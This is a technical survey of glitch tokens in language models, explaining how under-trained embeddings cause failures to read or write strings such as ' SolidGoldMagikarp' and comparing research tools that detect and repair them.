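| GPT-J | untied | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.063 | 1.003 | 0.06 |
| GPT2-small | tied | " TheNitrome" | 1.536 | 3.391 | 0.45 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | " TheNitrome" | 3.324 | 1.838 | 1.81 |

GPT-J best fits the explanation that unused embeddings shrink or stay at small starting values while training spreads the other tokens out around them. The tokens nearest to the centroid include " attRot", "EStreamFrame" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the listed distances are all between 0.062 and 0.064. If these vectors had all shrunk almost to zero, they would be in nearly the same place, and so at nearly the same distance from the centroid. But small random vectors of equal length would also be at similar distances, so these figures can't show whether the embeddings shrank or never moved.

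A commenter under the first post suspected that the clustering results came from tied embeddings. GPT-J is evidence against this, since its embeddings are untied and its anomalous tokens are relatively closer to the centre than those of GPT2-small.

In the two GPT-2 models, the tokens at the extreme are also almost equally distant. The 21 nearest tokens in GPT2-small lie between 1.530 and 1.537, and the 20 farthest in GPT2-xl between 3.321 and 3.340. Both lists mix anomalous strings with control characters (invisible codes for things like tabs), which Land and Bartolo also found to be untrained in GPT-2. The same push on all these vectors would produce roughly this pattern, although equal distances alone do not prove that the vectors lie close together.

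The derivation allows the group to end up near the centre in one model and far out in another, but does not predict this difference. An ordinary token is also the wrong answer at almost every position, so the same push acts on most of the vocabulary and shifts the centroid too. Unused tokens may end up near the shifted centroid or well beyond it, depending on how far each group moves. Why GPT2-small and GPT2-xl differ is still unexplained. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models may have started from different initial values, and proposed examining copies saved during training. Different initial values could be part of the answer, but tied rows do not stay where they started.

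In GPT2-small, the glitch tokens "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable" and "natureconservancy" are another exception, because they are among the tokens farthest from the centroid. They may have occurred many times in the training text but only in a few repetitive pages, which would have given them plenty of training in one narrow context. *Glitch Token Catalog* gives the example of "catentry", another string from shop software, which occurs in only four files but up to 194 times in one of them.

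Rumbelow and Watkins also wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token hard to repeat. They gave each model three examples of a string followed by a copy of it, and then one of 85 anomalous tokens to copy. GPT2-xl copied 43 of them, compared with 18 for GPT2-small and 17 for GPT-J. GPT-J is much larger than GPT2-xl and copied all 100 ordinary words in a control test, so its size can't explain its low score. But GPT-J's training text differed more from the text used to build the vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo confirmed about three times as many under-trained tokens in GPT-J as in GPT2-xl. The difference in copying may therefore come from how little training the tokens had, and their closeness to the centroid may be a side effect of that.

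### Why a central token is near everything

Hubness follows from the same distances. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the approximate distance between two vectors from their distances to the centroid. Two typical GPT2-small tokens, each 3.39 from the centroid, are about √(3.39² + 3.39²) = 4.79 apart. An anomalous token at 1.53 is about √(3.39² + 1.53²) = 3.72 from a typical token, so it is closer to most tokens than they are to each other, even though its string is unrelated to theirs.

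The same calculation explains why such tokens were nearest to the centres of groups they did not belong to. A group's centre is the average of its members, and averaging cancels much of what distinguishes them, so the centre lies nearer to the centroid than they do. If the centre is 1.5 from the centroid, a typical member is about √(3.39² − 1.5²) = 3.04 from the centre of its own group, while the anomalous token is about √(1.53² + 1.5²) = 2.14 from it. Typical members would be nearer than the anomalous token only in a tight group, whose centre is more than about 2.1 from the centroid.

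Under-training and hubness are therefore compatible explanations, because under-training can put a vector near the centroid, and the geometry makes any vector there a hub. In GPT2-xl, the anomalous tokens are far from the centroid, so by the same estimate they are unusually distant from other tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins nevertheless reported that anomalous tokens appeared among the nearest neighbours of almost any token in the models they examined. They ranked neighbours by cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors from zero and ignores their lengths, so a token can be far from the centroid and still rank as close.

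### Whether a central token can ever get the highest score

A position in the middle could also affect what a model can write. If three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth has (0, 0), then any final vector (a, b) gives them the logits a, b, −a − b and 0. The first three add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, and the fourth token can never have the single highest logit. The same is true of any token whose unembedding is a weighted average of others, because its logit is the same weighted average of theirs.

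One can look for such tokens by drawing many random directions, treating each as a final vector, and recording which token gets the highest logit. A token that never ranks first may lie inside the cloud formed by the others, or it may rank first only in a narrow range of directions that the random draws missed. Real final vectors are not random, so a token that ranks first in some random direction may still never do so in use.

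This argument concerns unembeddings, and GPT-J's unembeddings may not be central even though its embeddings are. It applies more directly to GPT2-small, where the two are the same. But even the token nearest the centroid may not lie inside the cloud, since it can still stick out in one of 768 dimensions. GPT2-small also copied 18 of the 85 anomalous strings, so unless it built them out of smaller tokens, those tokens can get the highest score.

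The argument fails for at least one token in GPT2-xl, "rawdownload". Its vector is the farthest from the centroid, and the farthest vector always lies on the outside of the cloud. Some final vector would therefore give "rawdownload" the highest logit in the vocabulary, but the layers would have to produce that vector from a prompt containing a token that hardly ever appeared in training.

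## How an untrained vector turns into an evasion, a wrong word or an insult

Suppose a user writes, "Please repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me." An untrained token can cause an error on the input side, if the model's layers can't identify it from its embedding, or on the output side, if its unembedding keeps its logit too low for the model to produce it.

The layers carry information between positions by a calculation called attention. For each position, a layer calculates three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current position with the keys of the earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

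weights = softmax(q · k / √d),

where q is the query, k stands for the keys and d is the length of these vectors. The layer then adds the weighted average of the values to the current position's vector. To copy a string, the model has to put most of the weight on the position that holds the string, and the value there has to identify it. Training on ordinary text gives the model a great deal of practice at this with common tokens. With an unused token, the key and the value come from a vector that training never shaped for reading.

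### A small example of each fault

Suppose a model's final vectors each have two numbers. The first encodes which word the layers have identified, and the second is always 1 and represents what all final vectors have in common. Training has pushed the glitch token's unembedding away from this common part, so the unembedding's second number is −4. The word "I" is the start of an excuse such as "I can't hear you."

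| Token | Unembedding | Logit after " hat", final vector (2, 1) | Logit after a glitch token read as nothing, (0, 1) | Logit after a glitch token read correctly, (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hat" | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| " hen" | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| "I" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| glitch token | (1.5, −4) | −1 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Model writes | | " hat" | "I" | " hat" |

When the user asks the model to repeat " hat", the model copies it. If the layers get nothing from a glitch token, no word stands out, and the model begins an excuse such as "I can't hear you", which is a natural reply to a request with a missing word.

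In the last column, the layers identify the glitch token perfectly, but the −4 makes its logit too low. The highest logit goes to " hat", whose unembedding points in a similar direction. An output fault could make a model write "distribute" instead of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the same way.

A wrong word can also come from the input side. If the glitch token's embedding resembles that of " hat", the layers will produce (2, 1) and the model will write " hat", as if the user had asked for it. Many models rescale the vector at each position before a layer uses it, so even a very short embedding can end up as a full-sized vector in an arbitrary direction. (In GPT-2 and GPT-3, the model also adds a vector for the token's position, which could outweigh a very short embedding.) So when a model is asked to repeat a string and writes the wrong word, we can't tell from that alone which fault caused it.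 We also need tasks in which the model has to read the token without writing it, or write it without reading it.

### Signs that models misread the tokens

A model can answer a question about a string without repeating the string. The "What is?" exchange is therefore more informative than a failed repetition, because ChatGPT had already asked for more context before the commenter told it to repeat anything.

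Another commenter got a similar result with the Japanese name for Zeus, which is also a single token in this vocabulary. When asked in Japanese who Zeus was, ChatGPT answered that it was ChatGPT. A Japanese speaker explained that the question without the name can mean "Who are you?", so the answer was reasonable. ChatGPT could still write the name it had failed to read. When the commenter asked who the father of Ares was, it answered with the same Japanese name, although it may have built the name out of smaller tokens.

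Sometimes ChatGPT replaced a glitch token with something that suited the context. When told to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "person" instead of " Mechdragon". It repeated "2+5=ertodd" as "2+5=7". In a Chinese passage from Sun Tzu about the cost of an army, it replaced " Mechdragon" with the character for gold, which appears there in the original. These replies are weaker evidence that the model misread the token, because they could also come from a fault in its output. If the model can't write the right token, the next most likely one is often a word that suits the context.

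The best evidence on "distribute" comes from a commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post, who asked text-davinci-003 to list words associated with each glitch token. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed words like "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", and nothing about gold or Pokémon. If the error arose only in the output, the list should have matched the actual string. It seems more likely that GPT-3 processed the token as something like "distribute", which would also explain why ChatGPT defined "disperse" when asked about the token.

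For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, the same prompt produced "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". The model could evidently read this token, even though it is on the list of strings that GPT-3 models had trouble repeating, so an output fault is the simpler explanation. Neither case is certain, because the commenter used only one prompt per token and a different model from the original search. But the two cases suggest that tokens on the list failed for different reasons.

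One could test how a model reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" by comparing the token's embedding with that of "distribute". A user in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens* asked for this comparison, but only OpenAI could have made it for GPT-3.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced glitch tokens in the input of ten open models with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. One model, for example, correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but describes a game about building forts when the name is the single token "fortawesome". They also generated passages containing 1,000 glitch tokens per model and measured how well each model predicted the 32 tokens after the glitch token. The replacement reduced the average loss on those 32 tokens by 3.8%. The text being predicted was identical, so the gain must come from how the models processed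 the text before it. The gain is modest, presumably because the rest of the passage already provides most of the information needed for the prediction.

### Signs that models cannot write the tokens

Outside researchers can measure the effect on output directly in GPT-2. Just before scoring, GPT-2 adds a fixed vector to the final vector, which raises or lowers each token's logit by a constant amount whatever the prompt. According to McCormick (2025), the largest increases go to very frequent words such as "the" and "and", and the largest decreases go to many word fragments and to very rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a prompt asks for one of these rare tokens, the rest of its logit has to be high enough to make up for the decrease.

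A commenter found a second handicap in GPT2-small. He used each token's unembedding as the final vector and checked which token got the highest logit. For some glitch tokens, it was a different token. This can happen when the other token's unembedding is longer. A token with the unembedding (0.5, 0.2) gets a logit of 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 from its own vector, while a token with the unembedding (2, 1) gets 2×0.5 + 1×0.2 = 1.2.

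He predicted from this that GPT2-small would write "pioneer" or "pioneers" when asked for " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a later note, he called the prediction half right because the model couldn't write the tokens he had found, but it didn't write the fragment " pione" either. The geometry of the unembeddings helped predict that a token would fail, but not which word would replace it. Real final vectors contain much more than a copy of one unembedding.

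A model can get around a suppressed token by spelling the string with smaller tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that ChatGPT sometimes repeated the beginning of a long glitch token and stopped where a shorter glitch token began. Davinci-instruct-beta stopped repeating in similar places but then wrote something else. Asked for " TPPStreamerBot", it wrote "The string is 'TPP practition'." The model had learned that the string starts with "TPP", so it could read at least part of the token. The next piece would have been "StreamerBot", which is also a glitch token, but the model wrote " practition" instead.

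To spell a token, the model must also have learned its letters from text that contains the token. There is no such text for an unused token, which would explain false spellings such as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D".

### The copying tests

Rumbelow and Watkins tested how well GPT-2 and GPT-J could copy the 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. Each prompt included three worked examples, which suits base models because they only have to continue a pattern. The models handled the anomalous tokens worse than other unfamiliar strings.

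| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are the more useful control. GPT-J copied every one, even though a random string means nothing and is almost certainly absent from the training data. Its tokenizer splits such a string into short pieces that are common in other text, so each piece has well-trained vectors. The failures are therefore due to the tokens that represent the failing strings, not to those strings being strange or meaningless.

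The tests don't distinguish faults in reading a token from faults in writing it, because either can spoil a copy. A commenter under the second post thought that GPT-J's untied tables would make rare tokens harder to repeat. In a tied model, the layers read the same vector that is used to score the token, so passing it along unchanged raises that token's score. In an untied model, the layers have to learn to turn one vector into the other, and they never learn to do this for an unused token.

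The size of this head start can be roughly estimated by assuming that the layers of a tied model pass along exactly the part of a token's vector that differs from the centroid. The token's own logit then exceeds the average logit by the square of its distance from the centroid. In GPT2-small, this gives 1.54² ≈ 2.4 for " TheNitrome" and 3.39² ≈ 11.5 for a typical token. In GPT2-xl, it gives 3.32² ≈ 11.0 for " TheNitrome" and 1.84² ≈ 3.4 for a typical token. The estimate fits the better copying in GPT2-xl, but it also wrongly implies that GPT2-xl copies anomalous tokens more easily than ordinary words.

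One reason a model often writes the wrong glitch token may be that the unused tokens have nearly the same vectors, as the training updates would suggest for a tied model. A final vector that raises the logit of one would then raise the logits of the others almost as much. GPT-3 made this mistake so often that Rumbelow and Watkins drew a graph of which tokens led to which others, and "SpaceEngineers" was an especially common substitute. The explanation remains a guess for GPT-3, which is probably untied.

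### What happens inside the layers

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens between the embedding and the final vector. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0. The model failed on 6,425. They then randomly sampled the same number of tokens that it had repeated correctly, ran a prompt with each token from both groups, and recorded the calculations that produced the first token of the reply.

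In every layer, they recorded the attention weights and the activity of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The attention weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were more erratic. When they reduced the MLP activity to two dimensions and plotted it, normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens were widely scattered.

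Zhang and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the two groups were in each layer. This is the average distance that one group's values would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. The gap was largest in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of the model's 32. They concluded that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the model.

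They found similar differences in two other models, although the attention weights did not shift the same way in every model. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the weights for normal tokens were mostly below 0.2 and those for glitch tokens mostly between 0.8 and 1. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, they centred on about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. In Qwen at least, a failed copy goes along with an unusually high weight, so glitch tokens don't fail simply because the model gives them too little attention.

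These results show that glitch tokens disturb the layers, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Zhang and colleagues grouped the tokens by whether the model's answer was right. The late layers prepare the answer, so they would differ between right and wrong answers whatever caused the error. The glitch group also contains a fifth of the vocabulary, far more than the one token in 380 that Rumbelow and Watkins classed as truly weird. Many of these tokens may be word fragments that the model completes, as ChatGPT completed "bsite" to "website".

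A stronger test is to change the model's internals or the tokens it receives and watch the result. By replacing glitch tokens with ordinary ones, Tang and colleagues fixed an average of 82.2% of those that the ten models had failed to repeat. The text and the model's weights stayed the same, so the fault must lie in how the text was represented. But the replacement avoids both problems at once, since the model now reads ordinary pieces and can also copy them one by one. Tang and colleagues also searched for the best split for each token. On three of the models, simply undoing the last merge fixed only 38% to 44% of the tokens that had failed a test of repetition, spelling or length.

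Their comparison with two other methods helps to locate the fault. Mixing a token's embedding with those of normal neighbours fixed 56.1% of the repetition failures. In an untied model, this changes only how the model reads the token, so each success there means that the model could already write the string. (In a tied model, it also changes the output side.) Zhang and colleagues' method, which corrects the MLP activity in later layers, fixed 22.9%, although they had reported a higher rate in their own tests. This suggests that much of the abnormal activity in the late layers results from misreading the token, and that correcting it there is often too late.

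### Why answers varied at temperature 0

Rounding errors can change a reply at temperature 0, as Rumbelow and Watkins suspected. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. A server may add the same numbers in a different order from one call to the next, depending on the hardware and what else it is processing.

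This affects every prompt, but it rarely matters when one token is much more likely than the rest. One commenter reported that even on ordinary prompts, OpenAI's service gave probabilities for likely tokens that varied by about 1% between calls. If the two best candidates have probabilities of 40.2% and 39.8%, a change of that size can reverse their order. The two replies to " guiActiveUn", "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", both start with "You are", so a single near-tie between " not" and " a" would be enough to separate them. The replies then diverge further because each new token depends on the ones before it.

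Rounding error is well established in general, and people familiar with the GPT models had told the discoverers that it could occasionally change a reply. The evidence that glitch tokens produce near-ties is more indirect. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) searched for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. This method found glitch tokens more accurately than earlier methods did across ten models. Glitch tokens thus tend to spread the probability over many possible next tokens, as one would expect if the model has little information about the string. But entropy can be high without a near-tie between the two most likely tokens, so a direct test would compare their probabilities at the point where two replies diverge.

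Near-ties would also explain why small changes of wording mattered so much. A different quotation mark shifts the logits far more than rounding does, so it can easily change which of several close candidates ranks first.

### Why the instruction-tuned models gave odder replies

Davinci-instruct-beta may have given stranger replies than the base models GPT-2 and GPT-J partly because it was tuned to follow instructions. A base model can continue a request with a missing word in many dull ways. An instruction-tuned model still produces an answer when it can't identify the string, and because it has no string to copy, the wording has to come from elsewhere. The many replies that address the user as "you" fit this explanation.

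This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 XL produced its grandiose lines without any such tuning. More tuning didn't make the replies odder either, as ChatGPT had much more tuning than davinci-instruct-beta but usually just stalled. Davinci-instruct-beta may have had enough tuning to answer every request but too little to make its answers uniform.

Size and training data could matter too, since GPT-3 is many times larger than GPT-2 or GPT-J and was trained on different data. The cleanest comparison would be to give the same tokens and prompts to davinci-instruct-beta and the GPT-3 base model it came from.

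Nobody had trained the base models to refuse requests, yet they gave apologies such as "I'm really, really, really sorry, but I'm unable to do that". Ordinary text prediction alone can therefore produce a reply that sounds like a refusal.

### The insults and " newcom"

The account so far explains why a model might write something other than the string, but not why it would write an insult. The insults may come from a common sentence pattern. "You're a jerk", "You're a nerd", "You are a banana" and "You're a funny little iz-a-gog" all open the same way, and the last two are not very hostile. Once the model has written "You're a", a noun has to follow, and in the dialogue it learned from, that noun is often an insult. This is conjecture, and it doesn't explain why "?????-?????-" produced the same insult every time in early 2023. One control would be to run the twelve templates with nothing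 between the quotation marks. If the same insults appeared, they would have little to do with the tokens.

The fragment " newcom" is just as puzzling. If many unused tokens lead to nearly the same final vector, the ordinary token that best matches that vector should appear in reply to many different strings. That would explain why GPT-3 often gave the same few substitutes and why GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have different vectors, did not share them, but it would not explain why " newcom" was the most common one.

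Rumbelow and Watkins similarly thought that " newcom" and the other recurring fragments might hold "privileged positions" among GPT-3's embeddings. They couldn't test this on GPT-3. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, three of the fragments had many anomalous tokens as near neighbours, but so did almost every token in those models.

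## Glitch tokens in later models, and how they are found and repaired

Land and Bartolo searched 24 open models from more than a dozen developers and found under-trained tokens in every one. The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI, which built the GPT-2 vocabulary that most of the strings discussed so far come from.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary takes hours, so Land and Bartolo use the model's weights to narrow the search. They first set aside tokens that a prompt can't test. Some of these hold only part of a character, because UTF-8 stores most characters outside the English alphabet as two to four bytes. Others are unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never produces them. To find these, they convert each token to text and tokenize that text again. If a different token comes back, the original is unreachable.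 In Cohere's Command R models, this test found more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens.

They then rank the remaining tokens by their vectors. In an untied model, they look for the shortest input embeddings, since those of unused tokens shrink or stay small. In a tied model, they look for the direction in which training pushes all unused tokens. To find it, they take some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders that the developer reserved for later, and average their vectors to get a reference vector u. They compare every other token's vector w with it using the cosine distance,

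distance = 1 − (w · u) / (|w| |u|),

where |w| is the length of w. The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Suppose two placeholders have the vectors (−2, 0.2) and (−2, −0.2), so that u is (−2, 0). A token at (−3, 0.3) has a distance of about 0.005 from u and is a strong suspect. An ordinary token at (1, 2) has a distance of about 1.45.

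Land and Bartolo test the top 2% of each ranking with prompts, because a suspicious vector doesn't prove that the token misbehaves. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows nearly 20 finished copies of the token. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the assistant repeats an unknown word in its answer. The third contains the token several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the tested token at any point. They consider the token confirmed as misbehaving only if that probability is below 1%.

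Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, because its makers could tell them how often each token had occurred in training. The length of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token had occurred, for both common and rare tokens. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, more than nine in ten of which were in the top 2%.

The test is strict about what counts as under-trained, because a model that has just seen a string 20 times may copy it even if it would fail on a single request. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens that pass their test can still cause errors, so their counts are best read as the number of severely under-trained tokens.

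### What the search found

The results vary a great deal between models.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
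| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo give 0.1% to 1% as the typical range. The true figure for Qwen1.5 32B is probably higher than the one in the table. They tested only 2,966 of its tokens and confirmed 83% of them, so there were very likely more below the cut-off.

Later models inherit some glitch tokens from earlier vocabularies. The string " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in Qwen1.5, Llama 3 and StableLM 2, which come from three different companies but all started from the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That vocabulary also allows a token to begin with a punctuation mark, as in "$PostalCodesNL". The character just before a name therefore changes how the tokenizer splits it, which makes each version rarer.

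The number of confirmed glitch tokens doesn't depend only on the vocabulary. Gemma 2B has about four times as many as Gemma 7B, and Command R has about four times as many as Command R+. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a token, but larger models don't always have fewer glitch tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 confirmed glitch tokens, while the small Llama 2 has 20.

Many models contain leftovers from merging and unused bytes. Placeholders are also common but mostly harmless, because developers deliberately reserve them for later features. Land and Bartolo were more surprised by control tokens that should have been untrained but weren't. They suspect the training text included code and guides about language models, which mention these tokens by name.

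Other tokens seem to come from mistakes in preparing the text. Yi 9B, a Chinese and English model, has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as "\n", and a faulty program may have removed the backslash and left the "n" attached to the next word. Many of the under-trained tokens in Mistral's models are punctuation ending in a carriage return, an invisible character that some systems put at the end of a line. Google's Gemma has tokens for German words spelled with the old long "s" and for the phrase "stock photos" in several languages.

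### Tests on commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private, so Land and Bartolo had to guess which tokens might be glitch tokens and test them only by prompting. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they tried the tokens that had failed in open models with the same vocabulary. For Anthropic's Claude 2, they searched the published tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones. They then put the candidates into Python code as a list of passwords and asked the model to rearrange the list without changing any password.

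All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Some then couldn't tell their incorrect version from the original, which suggests they had misread the string as well as miswritten it. Claude 2.1 also failed on some suspected glitch tokens, but none of them affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

GPT-4o also has a new, larger vocabulary, which brought new glitch tokens. Several seem to come from Chinese advertisements, such as " 天天中彩票APP", which promotes a lottery app. Another, a single Chinese character, appeared to make the model end its reply. Advertising spam is repetitive enough to get its own tokens, and OpenAI may then have filtered it out of the training text, as it may have done with the Reddit usernames in GPT-2.

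### Faster searches for glitch tokens

Other researchers have looked for tokens that misbehave, whatever the cause. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four open models and three commercial ones from OpenAI to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch if a model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 in three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total.

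Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tended to have embeddings close to one another, and used this to build a search tool called GlitchHunter. The tool links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into tight clusters. It tests a 5% sample of each cluster, drops the clusters in which every sampled token passes, and repeats the process on the rest. On eight open models this took an average of 73 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token. By Li and colleagues' definition, 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens, but it found only 63.2% of all the glitch tokens in the models. A search like this is likely to miss glitch tokens whose neighbours are normal.

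GlitchProber, developed by Zhang and colleagues, instead detects glitch tokens from activity inside the model's layers. It prompts the model to repeat a random tenth of the vocabulary and records the attention weights and MLP activity for each token. It then trains a simple classifier to recognize the tokens the model fails to repeat, and uses it to pick out likely glitch tokens in the rest of the vocabulary. On five models, GlitchProber found 64.47% of the glitch tokens in an average of 89 minutes, while GlitchHunter found 26.52% in 473 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also report no false positives, which the design guarantees because GlitchProber retests every candidate with the same prompt that defines a glitch token.

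GlitchMiner, the method that Wu describes, searches for tokens that give the model's prediction a high entropy. The formula is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all the tokens that could come next. If a model gives three candidates 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.11. If it gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the entropy is about 1.09.

Calculating the entropy for every token would be as slow as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token, calculates the entropy and its gradient (how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly), and applies this to the 32 nearest tokens:

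H(new token) ≈ H(old token) + gradient · (new embedding − old embedding).

The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the method searches only near neighbours. It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy.

Wu counts a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three different templates. On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested were glitch tokens, and 980 of the first 2,000. This was about 10% better than the best earlier method. The success rate fell from 61% in the first thousand tokens to 37% in the second.

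### Why the counts differ so widely

Llama 2 7B shows how much depends on the definition, because several groups have tested it.

| Source | A token is a glitch if | Number found | Share of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | its probability stays below 1% after highly repetitive prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues | the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | about 2,300 | 7% |
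| Zhang and colleagues | the model fails to repeat it after one plain request | 6,425 | 20% |

(The second figure is a calculation. GlitchHunter found an average of 1,494 glitch tokens in this model, which Li and colleagues give as 65% of the total.)

Land and Bartolo seem to have tested the base model, while the other two groups tested the chat version, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The amount of help the prompt gives matters more. Zhang and colleagues found almost three times as many failures with one task as Li and colleagues found with three. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the model's answer already begins with words like "Here is the repeated string", so the string naturally comes next. Zhang and colleagues simply asked the model to repeat the string, which leaves it free to chat, correct the spelling or leave something out. The model must therefore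 be able to repeat most of their 6,425 tokens when the prompt is more helpful.

Land and Bartolo's counts are also low partly because they tested only the top 2% of suspects, but this probably isn't the main reason. When they tested the entire vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, the total rose only to 191.

The spelling and counting tasks add another kind of failure, since a model may well have seen a word thousands of times and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues, who use the same three tasks, found that between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each of their ten models failed only the counting task. They point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes this task, so the models can count, and some tokens are harder than others. But length or unusual spelling could make a token hard even if it was common in training.

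Many of the tokens in these larger counts are probably not under-trained. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 share a vocabulary and training data, so they should have roughly the same under-trained tokens. Yet Li and colleagues found that the two models had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 33.56%. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also share a vocabulary, the overlap was 65.04%. They also found that glitch tokens made up, on average, more than 2% of the tokens in each of three popular collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. At least some glitch tokens must therefore be common, and common tokens are unlikely to be under-trained.

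Their list even includes a case in which GPT-4 declined to repeat a slur. The model did fail to repeat the string, but not because of how it processes the token.

The replies that Li and colleagues collected also show typical behaviour better than the 2023 catalogue does. They sorted the failures into five types. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it wrote random characters in 72% of cases, usually in answer to a string of punctuation, and repeated the request or asked for clarification in 24%. Spelling mistakes made up about 2% of failures, and refusals and unrelated words less than 1% each.

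### The models of 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures come from Tang and colleagues, who tested every token in ten open models on the three tasks. Depending on the model, 11.9% to 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one task. They also counted failures under two narrower definitions. The table shows five of the models, ordered from the highest overall share of failures to the lowest.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
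|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 32,000 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |

The newer models at the bottom do better, but they are also larger, and size seems to help. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fails on 17.2% of its vocabulary, while the 70-billion-parameter version fails on 12.4% of the same vocabulary. In the Gemma 4 family, the share falls from 18.4% in the small model to 13.8% in the large one.

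These percentages count nearly any slip in repeating a token as a failure, so they don't mean that training missed a tenth of each vocabulary. Tang and colleagues found 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues also included incomplete characters, which Land and Bartolo had set aside, and required the reply to match the string exactly. Their figures show that current models still fail on many tokens, but a test this strict can't show whether severe under-training has become rarer since 2024.

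How much these failures matter depends on the task, and a model can usually solve a problem without reading every word in it correctly. Tang and colleagues looked for glitch tokens in four standard sets of test questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and found them in only 1.9% of the questions. Their repair method changed the input in 489 cases, but the model's answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only seven of these.

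The effect is much larger when the answer depends on the string itself. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. They asked the models questions about something with the token in its name, had them copy a sentence containing the token, and used the token as a name in a piece of code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

There is less evidence about the newest commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite online posts as signs that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 post is a user's bug report about a reply that repeated itself endlessly. An under-trained token can cause such a loop, but so can other things, and a single report doesn't show the cause. For GPT-5, they cite *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, which draws on the weights of a related open model.

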